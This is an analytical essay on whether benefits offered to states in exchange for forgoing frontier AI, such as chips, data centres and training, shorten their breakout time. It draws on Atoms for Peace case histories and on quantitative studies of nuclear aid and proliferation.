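# When the benefits offered for AI restraint help the recipient break out of it

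## What is offered in return for AI restraint, and how can it weaken the restraint?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Some researchers fear that future models will help people make biological weapons or will escape human control. They have proposed restraint agreements, under which a state agrees not to develop frontier AI, or some dangerous form of it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other states therefore have to join for the agreement to last, and Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging them to do so by offering security and access to AI infrastructure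 for permitted uses.

Chips, data centres and technical training attract states that want a share in AI, but a state would also need them to build a frontier model itself. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when its Atoms for Peace programme spread civilian nuclear technology. No known agreement yet offers a state benefits for forgoing frontier AI, so the evidence on whether such offers would work comes from nuclear history, formal models of bargaining and today's trade in AI.

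### The bargain and the way out of it

Suppose one state, the provider, offers another, the recipient, a benefit worth $1 billion a year for as long as the recipient builds no frontier model. A benefit offered on such a condition is an inducement. Each year the recipient can stay in the agreement and collect the benefit, or it can break out, which means leaving or violating the agreement to build frontier AI independently. It has reason to stay if the remaining benefits are worth more to it than its own frontier model would be, after subtracting the cost and delay of getting one.

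Breakout time measures that delay, from the recipient's decision to break out until it would have a frontier model of its own. Suppose it is five years on the day of signing. If the provider supplies medicines, breakout time a decade later will be about the same, other things being equal. If the provider instead builds a data centre on the recipient's soil and trains the engineers who run it, breakout time may have fallen to two years by then. The provider can withhold further benefits, but the data centre will still be in the recipient's territory and the engineers will still have their training. Retained capacity is whatever the recipient can still do towards a frontier model after the provider has withdrawn the benefit.

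The prospect of more benefits gives the recipient a reason to stay in the agreement, while the benefits already delivered make it easier to leave, and these accumulate over time. The recipient may promise never to use its new strength, but bargaining theory gives reasons to doubt that such a promise can be binding.

Whether a breakout time is too short depends on how quickly others can notice and respond. Five years leaves time for diplomacy, then sanctions, then harsher measures, but six months may not. Scher and colleagues concede that letting any AI chips exist could make breakout time dangerously short, but are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce would make up for it.

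Existing estimates are rough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a lagging state that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build the facilities for them. The fastest frontier data centre to date took around 4 months to build, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first assumes that nobody can sell the state chips, while the second assumes a state outside the agreement and covers only construction, not the training run or the search for people able to carry it out. Even so, the range from months to a decade suggests that the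 time needed may depend heavily on whether a state already has the chips.

The essay *AI breakout time*, on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase slightly differently, to mean the time that a skilled team with ample resources would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. This measures where the agreement draws its limit, whereas breakout time in the sense above depends on what a particular state owns and knows.

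### What a frontier model requires

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms, skilled people and energy. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes as chips, data centres or cloud services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $78 million, and a projection that a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Chips are also hard to obtain because single companies control several steps in making them and governments restrict their export.

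The other inputs are also scarce. Some of the largest known training datasets hold more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Developers rarely publish everything an outsider would need to repeat a training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research. A gigawatt data centre of the kind Finke describes draws about as much power as one large nuclear reactor produces.

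These inputs are complements: each is worth most to a state that already has the others. A little arithmetic shows what follows for breakout time. Suppose the recipient can work on everything at once, and would need one year to gather data and work out training methods, two years to secure power, three to assemble a team and five to obtain chips. Leaving aside the training run itself, the slowest item sets the pace:

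breakout time = max(1, 2, 3, 5) = 5 years

If the provider only trains the team, breakout time remains five years because the chips are still missing. If it only delivers the chips, breakout time falls to three years. If it does both, breakout time falls to two years, with power now the slowest item. Training therefore shortens breakout time only once the recipient has the chips. Help matters most when it supplies the input the recipient lacks, so a provider cannot judge a benefit without knowing what the recipient already has and what other providers are sending.

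Dennis and colleagues treat this interdependence as a weakness of benefit-sharing. A country that receives plenty of chips but has few engineers will get little out of them, so useful sharing may have to supply several resources together. The same interdependence helps a restraint agreement when only one resource is shared, because breakout time stays long. But the coordinated package that would do most for development would also do most to shorten breakout time.

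Better algorithms can replace some of the compute, however, so the complementarity is incomplete. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cluster that can do only a ninth of the necessary computation on delivery could do all of it two years later, if its owner kept up with the algorithms. Chips wear out and the frontier moves on, but a fixed level of dangerous capability comes within reach of old hardware even if the provider sends nothing more.

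### Which benefits build capacity

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a provider can share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds of AI.

Sharing development resources is meant to build the recipient's capacity to develop AI. It covers compute, data, training for engineers and information about how to train models, and its advocates want developers in poorer countries to be able to make their own systems. These resources differ in how much the recipient keeps if the provider stops sharing. A provider can scale cloud service up or down, or end it, but a chip in the recipient's own building is much harder to recover.

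A recipient given access to a finished AI system can mostly just use it. A health ministry that queries a foreign model over the internet gets answers but learns little about building such a model, and the provider can cut off access. The exception is when the recipient can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep it, run it and train it further.

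Cash is the hardest benefit to classify, though it looks the most harmless. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend it on AI resources, on access to AI systems or on something unrelated. It can add to a state's AI capacity if the input the state lacks is for sale. A state short of engineers can raise salaries and hire abroad, but export controls may stop a state short of advanced chips from buying them. Earmarking the money for roads or clinics helps less than it seems to, because the recipient can then spend its own road budget on data centres.

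*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), one of the first detailed proposals for offering benefits in return for AI restraint, describes a framework in which member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep high-risk systems from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and could include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, domestic capacity-building and cash. This is a milder form of restraint, since members could still develop frontier models that met the common safety standards. But O'Keefe warns that under a badly designed scheme a state could defect and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. A sound scheme would therefore have to strengthen its members and still hold up if they defected.

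The warning matters for how the framework would enforce its rules. Under the penalty O'Keefe describes, a noncompliant state is expelled and loses access to frontier hardware and software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly builds a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" around control of advanced chips. Exclusion is much less of a threat to a state whose data centres have already been filled by earlier benefits than to one that has few chips and needs more next year.

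Distinguishing between sharing benefits and sharing power helps show where the danger begins. A provider shares benefits when it makes the recipient better off but leaves the balance of power between them roughly unchanged, as with development aid or monitored access to a model. It shares power when the transfer changes that balance, for example by giving the recipient the weights of a frontier model or a veto over how the provider deploys its most advanced systems. The line is blurred, because a large enough gift of money that the provider cannot take back starts to resemble a transfer of power.

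Offering benefits that do not add to the recipient's power may be enough for a state with no serious AI programme to give up. A state that abandons an advanced programme takes a larger risk, because the provider might later keep the technology, stop providing what it promised and leave the state with nothing. Such a state may refuse any offer that does not make it stronger. The states whose restraint matters most are therefore also the most likely to ask for the kind of offer that shortens breakout time.

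### Why recipients ask for capacity

Poorer states also have reasons to want more than money and subscriptions. Dennis and colleagues name technological self-determination as one of the main motives for benefit-sharing. This is a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. The summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that a share of the proceeds may do nothing to advance self-determination. Funders of AI in developing countries share this concern. At a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, leaders from government, business and philanthropy discussed how countries of the Global South could build their own skills, infrastructure and institutions rather than remain only consumers of the technology (Gulf News, *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, 2026).

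An offer that ignores the recipient's motive may fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, was more successful. The Soviet rejection shows that a state can reject a safety agreement because of how it would affect the state's standing, although one refusal by a rival superpower doesn't show what Kenya or Brazil would accept today.

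Capacity-building can also support restraint. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state has less to lose by staying out of a race if it trusts that it will share in the gains. But they also caution, based on models of AI competition, that sharing AI technology can narrow the gap between leader and laggard, which can draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out. Both effects are plausible, and which prevails depends largely on what the provider shares.

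A conflict over dependence is harder to resolve. A benefit that the provider can switch off is the safest kind for the provider but the most dangerous for the recipient. A provider could wait until hospitals and ministries rely on its model, then threaten to withdraw it unless the government changes some unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of coercion. They also count restrictions on developing competing models among the conditions that could undermine a recipient's independence, and a restraint agreement is itself such a restriction. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes both capacity-building and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities among its pillars. A provider can pursue both at once only if it builds capacity in ways that do not spread dangerous capabilities, and designers of such agreements have several ideas for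 doing so.

### What states and institutions offer now

The closest existing counterparts are development and export programmes, and the accounts of them mention no requirement that recipients forgo frontier AI. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The UN has also endorsed a network of AI capacity-building centres. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya urge global collaboration on AI Capacity-Building Network* lists Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, Trinidad and Tobago, India and Kazakhstan among those committed to joining. China is one of the two leading developers of frontier AI and has not given it up to take part.

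Smaller schemes offer access to computing directly. The UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, have promised African developers better access to computing for priority pilot projects. iAfrica's *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* notes that the two organisations have published neither a budget nor an allocation.

National programmes combine development aid with export promotion. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa in November 2025, and a year later an official of its export finance office said that a little over a tenth of the money was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The initiative finances Emirati exporters as well as African development. Dennis and colleagues record nearly $8 million in US Export-Import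 Bank financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, and a separate US government partnership that pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access.

Critics say such efforts build too little independence. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's approach relies on investment from the large technology companies and so risks deepening reliance on their infrastructure. The sums are also small compared with the cost of frontier development. If a single training run comes to need $1 billion of compute, Guterres's entire fund would pay for three. He also wants the fund to cover skills and data, and many countries would have to share it.

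## What did Atoms for Peace hand over, and what did recipients do with it?

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower warned the UN General Assembly that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would spread to more countries, perhaps to all of them. His *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (Eisenhower Library, 1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for use in medicine, agriculture and generating electricity in regions short of power.

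Eisenhower did not ask the countries receiving the material to renounce nuclear weapons. He hoped the scheme would begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles, but those belonged to the providers. The name Atoms for Peace soon covered more than his proposal. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, follows common usage and applies it to all open international cooperation on civil nuclear technology, including Soviet and European help.

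### Why the United States made the offer

Atoms for Peace was partly meant to slow the Soviet arms build-up. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, explains the reasoning. American planners feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs to destroy the hundred largest American cities in a single attack. The United States had far more fissionable material, so if both countries contributed some to a common bank, it could keep its lead while the Soviet Union fell short of the number of bombs needed for such an attack. The plan also avoided the intrusive inspections that the Soviet Union had resisted in the Baruch Plan. But an essay in Persuasion notes that the two countries never made the joint contributions.

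The programme was also meant to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* attributes the end of American nuclear secrecy largely to a fear that the Soviet Union would soon offer its own nuclear help and score a propaganda victory in the developing world. A 1957 progress report, in an archive hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD, lists official objectives that include maintaining American leadership, forestalling Soviet exploitation of the peaceful atom, keeping access to raw materials and, last on the list, preventing diversion to weapons.

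American officials knew that recipients could use plutonium from the reactors to make weapons. At talks in Moscow in March 1954, Soviet officials asked how the United States could slow the spread of weapons by distributing reactors that would produce more plutonium. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, told the State Department that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had some plutonium. But a provider that fears losing recipients to a rival finds it hard to insist on strict conditions.

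### From promises about equipment to a promise about weapons

In August 1954 Congress changed the law to allow exports of nuclear technology and material if the recipient promised not to use them to develop weapons. The promise covered only the items supplied, so a state could keep its promise and still build a bomb by other means. The new policy also "ordinarily" required recipients to send used fuel to American plants for processing, account for their material and accept inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials did not enforce these rules very strictly, and other suppliers required less.

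Twelve countries, including India, drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which came into force on 29 July 1957, according to the agency's own history. The IAEA was to spread civil nuclear technology and to check, through inspections and accounting known as safeguards, that recipients did not divert what they received to military use.

During the negotiations the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, proposed that states receiving help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, and the plutonium in it, to the agency. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and NuclearPolicy101 reports that Washington told Wadsworth to give way. Eisenhower wanted the agency to exist, and the danger seemed remote because he doubted that nuclear power would be economical for at least a decade. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that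 even strict inspections could leave as much as a tenth of nuclear fuel production unaccounted for, and that inspectors would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned these narrow promises into a general one. All members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to make or acquire any nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another obtain it. No other agreement comes as close to rewarding states for restraint about a dangerous technology. But a member may leave on three months' notice and does not have to return what it has received.

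### What recipients received

The United States began helping friendly countries before the IAEA existed. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (Nuclear Secrecy, 1954), a government report from December 1954, describes three interim schemes: a school for reactor engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, further courses at Oak Ridge, and help building research reactors, with enriched uranium to run them. Research reactors are small reactors used for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. Within about a year of the speech, the United States had also declassified hundreds of studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries.

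The information may have mattered as much as the hardware. Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalls that when Eisenhower spoke, almost everything about nuclear technology was secret. At a 1955 UN conference in Geneva, the nuclear powers competed to display their knowledge. The United States brought a small working reactor, and France disclosed all it knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel.

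A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and reprocessing chemically separates it from the used fuel. A state can therefore get weapons material either with an enrichment plant or with a suitable reactor and reprocessing skills. Potter's *Atoms for Peace Program* describes the dilemma that civil and military uses rest on essentially the same raw materials and technology.

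Some early planners tried to limit the danger by recommending that the United States set aside uranium "of less than weapon quality" for small reactors abroad, according to a paper in the collection of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. But providers later exported large amounts of weapons-grade uranium as reactor fuel, which Hymans calls the most obvious excess of the period.

### India

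India already had a nuclear programme, led by an ambitious physicist, Homi Bhabha. In 1955 Canada agreed to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor called CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and its fissile material only for peaceful purposes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). The two governments signed the formal agreement in April 1956. Canada would pay for the design and manufacture, supervise the installation and train the staff, while India would provide the site, labour and local materials (NonPro Archive, *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). According to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canada's reactor exports, Canada contributed $9.5 million of a total of about $17 million, and CIRUS was modelled on a Canadian reactor designed to make plutonium for American weapons.

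The United States supplied the heavy water that CIRUS needed to sustain its reaction. It was so eager to win India's favour that it agreed to sell ten tons four years before the reactor was finished, the Arms Control Association reports. Between 1954 and 1974 it also provided India with more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants. Three-quarters of that went to the Tarapur power station, for which American officials had insisted on international safeguards. But the plutonium for India's bomb came from CIRUS, so the heavy water did more for the weapons programme than the much larger sum spent on Tarapur.

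Canada's terms for the CIRUS plutonium were loose. India could run the reactor on a mixture of Canadian and other fuel, and nobody could then tell which fuel the plutonium had come from. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, India could offer Canada an amount of plutonium equivalent to what the Canadian fuel had produced, and Canada had first refusal on whatever India did not want to keep. An American official who heard these terms concluded that the Canadians had no safeguards.

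India still had to separate the plutonium, so it built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, which an account reposted on RallyPoint dates to 1964. It also had some foreign help with this step, as NuclearPolicy101 counts India among the states that benefited from the disclosures in Geneva. But India organised the programme, built the plant and designed the explosive itself.

On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Carnegie Endowment says India cheated. The Indian government denied that the test broke its promise of peaceful use, although the United States had warned India in 1970 that it would not accept any nuclear explosive as a peaceful use of the reactor's plutonium. The dispute was possible because the agreements used the phrase "peaceful purposes" without explicitly ruling out explosions.

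India had never made a general promise to forgo nuclear weapons, and it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its case shows how a recipient can turn civil help to military use when the conditions are vague and weakly enforced. It is much weaker evidence of what a state will do after accepting benefits in exchange for giving up weapons altogether.

### Pakistan

Pakistan had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace, and the Arms Control Association blames the American campaign for arousing its interest in one. The United States trained Pakistani scientists and supplied a small research reactor, which started up near Islamabad in 1965. The IAEA later helped Pakistan explore for uranium. Pakistan accepted this help on the condition that it be used peacefully but, like India, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

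Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, a few weeks after losing a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh. It lacked a way to make weapons material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found one in Europe. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, which separate its isotopes by spinning it at great speed. Khan copied centrifuge designs, learned which firms made the parts, and returned home in 1975. Pakistan then built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, buying much of the equipment from European companies, and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

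Khan got his access by studying at European universities and taking an ordinary job, not through a nuclear aid programme. Hymans writes that Khan's career as a spy would have ended almost immediately if his Dutch employers had followed their own basic security rules. This weakens the Arms Control Association's claim that Pakistan diverted American assistance to military uses. The claim is more plausible for trained people than for the American reactor, because the uranium in Pakistan's first weapons came from Kahuta.

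It is hard to say how much the civil help contributed to Pakistan's bomb. Stolen designs are of little use to a country without engineers or uranium, and Pakistan had acquired some of both through cooperation. But it had them for years without coming close to a bomb, and the programme moved quickly only after Khan brought home the missing technology.

### Iran

The United States gave civil nuclear help to Iran, then an ally, from 1957 to 1979. Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, lists the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material and can be used to separate plutonium. Washington wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's policy on oil prices. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, so a general promise not to acquire nuclear weapons bound it for the last nine years of American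 aid.

In 1979 a revolution replaced the Shah's government with the Islamic Republic, which inherited the reactor and the promise. Between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly experimented with separating plutonium from fuel pellets it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor. Fuhrmann counts this as an indirect American contribution to an Iranian weapons programme. The experiments produced far too little plutonium for a bomb, but they gave Iran practice in separating it.

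Enrichment, which caused the later crisis, had a different origin. Khan's network began selling Iran centrifuge designs and parts in the late 1980s, and in 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. A 2015 agreement limited the programme in return for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

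The American-supplied reactor in Tehran had a minor role even here. When Iran first enriched uranium to nearly 20%, in 2010, it said it needed the material to fuel that reactor. More than thirty years after American aid had stopped, the reactor still gave Iran a civilian reason to expand an enrichment capacity it had obtained elsewhere.

### Yugoslavia

Hymans uses the case of Yugoslavia to argue that aid can also weaken a weapons programme. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted a large nuclear programme and got help from both sides in the Cold War.

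Yugoslavia had some nuclear expertise before the aid arrived. Pavle Savić, the first head of its main nuclear institute at Vinča, had done research in Paris that contributed to the discovery of fission. The head of Norway's nuclear programme visited in 1952, before Eisenhower's speech, and thought that Yugoslavia lacked only money. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build a 6.5-megawatt research reactor, and supplied its fuel without conditions. The United States offered a smaller reactor in 1960, together with $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers taught reprocessing from 1962. When the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium in 1966, Yugoslavia appeared to be well on its way to a weapon.

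To explain why it never reached that goal, Hymans draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished three responses to a failing organisation: staying loyal, complaining and leaving. Foreign training made loyalty less appealing and the other two more so. A physicist with an international reputation had more to lose from secret work that he could not publish. Friends abroad made it riskier for the regime to punish him if he objected. They also knew his abilities and could find him a job if he left.

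Many scientists took those opportunities. Yugoslavia sent 440 people abroad for specialised training during the 1950s, and although most came back, many of the most talented did not. By 1961 six of the seven men who had led its three main institutes had resigned, and four of them had left the country. Ivan Supek, the founding director of the institute in Zagreb, stayed and campaigned against the regime's nuclear plans, using his fame abroad as protection. The government halved the programme's funding in 1966. Two years later French visitors to Vinča reported that a fifth of its scientific staff were working abroad.

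In 1974, a few weeks after India's test, Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb, which would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Yugoslavia had recently joined. Ivo Slaus, a physicist at the meeting, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff, and within a month he left for a research post at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

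Hymans blames Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb mainly on bad management, and argues that foreign ties made its effects worse. The evidence fits that modest claim but doesn't show how much the foreign ties mattered. Yugoslavia opened its borders to emigration at about the time its nuclear budget collapsed, so many of the later emigrants might have left anyway. The earlier departures are stronger evidence, because the regime strictly controlled emigration in the 1950s and a foreign fellowship was one of the few ways out.

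Hymans also accepts that India was different. It had enough scientists to withstand the loss of some, and it ran its programme well. Khan's career shows a different risk, because he went abroad, learned a critical technology and came home. Training scientists abroad reduces a state's capacity only if enough of the good ones stay there.

### The years between gift and use

Recipients put the help to military use only after long delays. India tested its device 18 years after signing the agreement for CIRUS. Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister when India accepted the reactor, and his daughter Indira Gandhi authorised the test a decade after his death. In Iran, 31 years passed between the first American aid and the first known plutonium experiments, which were carried out by a government hostile to the United States. A provider can assess the current government's intentions, but it cannot know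 who will control the equipment a generation later, or how wars and rivalries will have changed the recipient's aims.

Tito, by contrast, ruled Yugoslavia throughout, but he waited too long to give his order. By then, the people who might have carried it out had left or lost interest. A reactor can sit unused for decades, but it is hard to keep a team of specialists together without salaries and interesting work.

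Iran and Yugoslavia are better examples of exchanging benefits for restraint, since both joined the treaty and later did secret work that conflicted with it. But they fit imperfectly, because most of Yugoslavia's aid came before the treaty existed, and the United States helped Iran mainly to secure an ally. The four countries are also not a fair sample, because historians study them for their attempts to get the bomb. The Arms Control Association points to Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea, where the safeguards and norms that grew out of Atoms for Peace helped to detect and defeat military diversion. Dozens of other countries received reactors or training and never tried to build a weapon, and any estimate of the danger of such help has to include them.

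## Does peaceful nuclear help make weapons programmes more likely?

To find out how often peaceful nuclear help leads to a weapons programme, researchers compare all states that received help with those that did not. They ask whether recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme, and whether recipients that started one were more likely to succeed. Help could affect either outcome without affecting the other. The main studies reach different answers, partly because they use different definitions of help.

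### Cooperation agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that this holds even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

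A year earlier, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann had explained why he expected this. Civil help leaves a state with trained people, equipment and a bureaucracy for nuclear work, and these accumulate with each new agreement. If a leader later considers a bomb, much of the preparation is already done. Fuhrmann tested the idea with Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a state raises or lowers the rate at which states without a programme start one. The claim is about likelihood, so it isn't disproved by Germany and Japan, which have long been able to build bombs but have not done so.

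The number of agreements a state has signed is only a rough measure of the help it got. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), the United States must conclude a framework agreement before it exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. But NTI, a nuclear security organisation, notes that these agreements do not authorise any specific transfer. An agreement that led to several reactors counts the same as one that led to nothing. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one. The bigger worry is that governments keen on nuclear technology for any reason, including a military one, may sign more agreements.

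### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design

Matthew Kroenig studied a much narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance. This means help with designing or building weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. By his count, only 12 countries have received it since 1950. Fuhrmann reports that Kroenig found strong evidence that such help makes a state more likely to get the bomb, and no evidence that ordinary civil help does. Kroenig did not examine whether ordinary help leads states to start weapons programmes.

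Sensitive help is likely to matter more because producing the enriched uranium or plutonium is by far the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. The six countries that have enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through fine filters, took an average of 4.8 years from the start of the programme to the first enriched uranium. A supplier that provides a working plant can spare the recipient much of that effort.

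The line between sensitive and ordinary help is less clear in practice. Fuhrmann describes India's reprocessing plant as indigenous, yet India bought chemical processing equipment for it from the United States and Europe, and American training helped significantly with the work. Fuhrmann also suspects that Kroenig found no effect of ordinary help because of how he measured it.

Kroenig was one of four critics who responded to Fuhrmann in *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig and Fuhrmann both think that foreign supplies help to spread nuclear weapons, but they differ on which kinds of help are risky. If Kroenig is right, a provider can train engineers and build research reactors at little risk, as long as it withholds enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. If Fuhrmann is right, no category of help is safe, and the provider can only choose between larger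 and smaller risks.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the help the IAEA has given its members since 1972. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel) from other projects. They describe three ways this help could assist a weapons programme. It supplies resources, which can free the state's own money and staff for other work. It gives scientists hands-on knowledge they could not get from published papers. It also puts them in contact with foreign experts, who may be useful later.

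Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving help with the fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. This result is more convincing because they separated fuel-cycle projects from other aid. If governments that wanted a bomb simply attracted more aid of every kind, medical and agricultural projects should predict weapons programmes too. But a government planning a bomb would ask for fuel-cycle projects in particular, so the separation doesn't settle whether the aid led to the programme. Brown and Kaplow also tested the start of a programme separately from its continuation. This helps because a state already building a bomb has an obvious use for fuel-cycle projects, so aid during a programme is little evidence of why it began.

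In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) cites these studies as evidence that researchers largely agreed that nuclear technology and know-how make the spread of weapons more likely. He then tests the effect of nuclear energy programmes, which those studies had not directly examined, and reaches a different conclusion.

### Power reactors

Miller asked whether states that generate nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 2009, 28 countries with such energy programmes never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started an energy programme beforehand. Only Argentina had a power reactor running at the time.

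Miller then compared annual rates. A country-year is one country observed for one year, so a country observed from 1954 to 2000 can contribute up to 47. The last column of the table is calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
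| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

The result depends on whether reactors under construction count as energy programmes. If they do, states with energy programmes started weapons programmes at more than twice the rate of other states. But that comparison rests on about four weapons programme starts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

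States that build power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway. To account for this, Miller estimated nine statistical models, pairing each of three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. The controls included industrial capacity, income per head, alliances with nuclear powers and recent military disputes. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the models, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero at the usual 95% confidence level in any of the nine.

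He deliberately left out some obvious controls, including sensitive assistance and the number of cooperation agreements. A power programme may lead to weapons by bringing in such help, and holding the help constant would hide that part of the effect. He still did not find that energy programmes are dangerous, even though leaving out these controls made that result easier to find.

There have been so few weapons programmes that the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Once Miller took economic and industrial capacity into account, his broadest measure of an energy programme was associated with 40% higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year. For a state with a 0.20% chance a year, that would raise the chance to about 0.28%. At a constant rate, its chance over twenty years would rise from about 3.9% to 5.5%. Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect, multiplying the odds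 by about seven.

A single country can also shift the results. In the simplest model, without economic controls, the link between energy programmes and weapons came close to statistical significance. It weakened considerably when Miller dropped Iran, whose energy programme was dormant when its weapons programme began. The coding Miller uses classes Yugoslavia as having considered nuclear weapons without taking major steps, not as having pursued them, even though Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb in 1974.

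The evidence that energy programmes help states succeed in getting weapons is even weaker. Of the nine states that sought weapons while they had an energy programme, four got them (44%). Of the eight without one, three did (37.5%). North Korea, one of those three, counts as having no energy programme because its reactors were secret and unconnected to power lines, and because foreign builders abandoned the power reactors they had started there. If it were counted as having one, the rates would be 50% and about 29%. Even that difference is not statistically significant, and two other lists of weapons programmes show no clear advantage for states with energy programmes.

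### Why both results can be right

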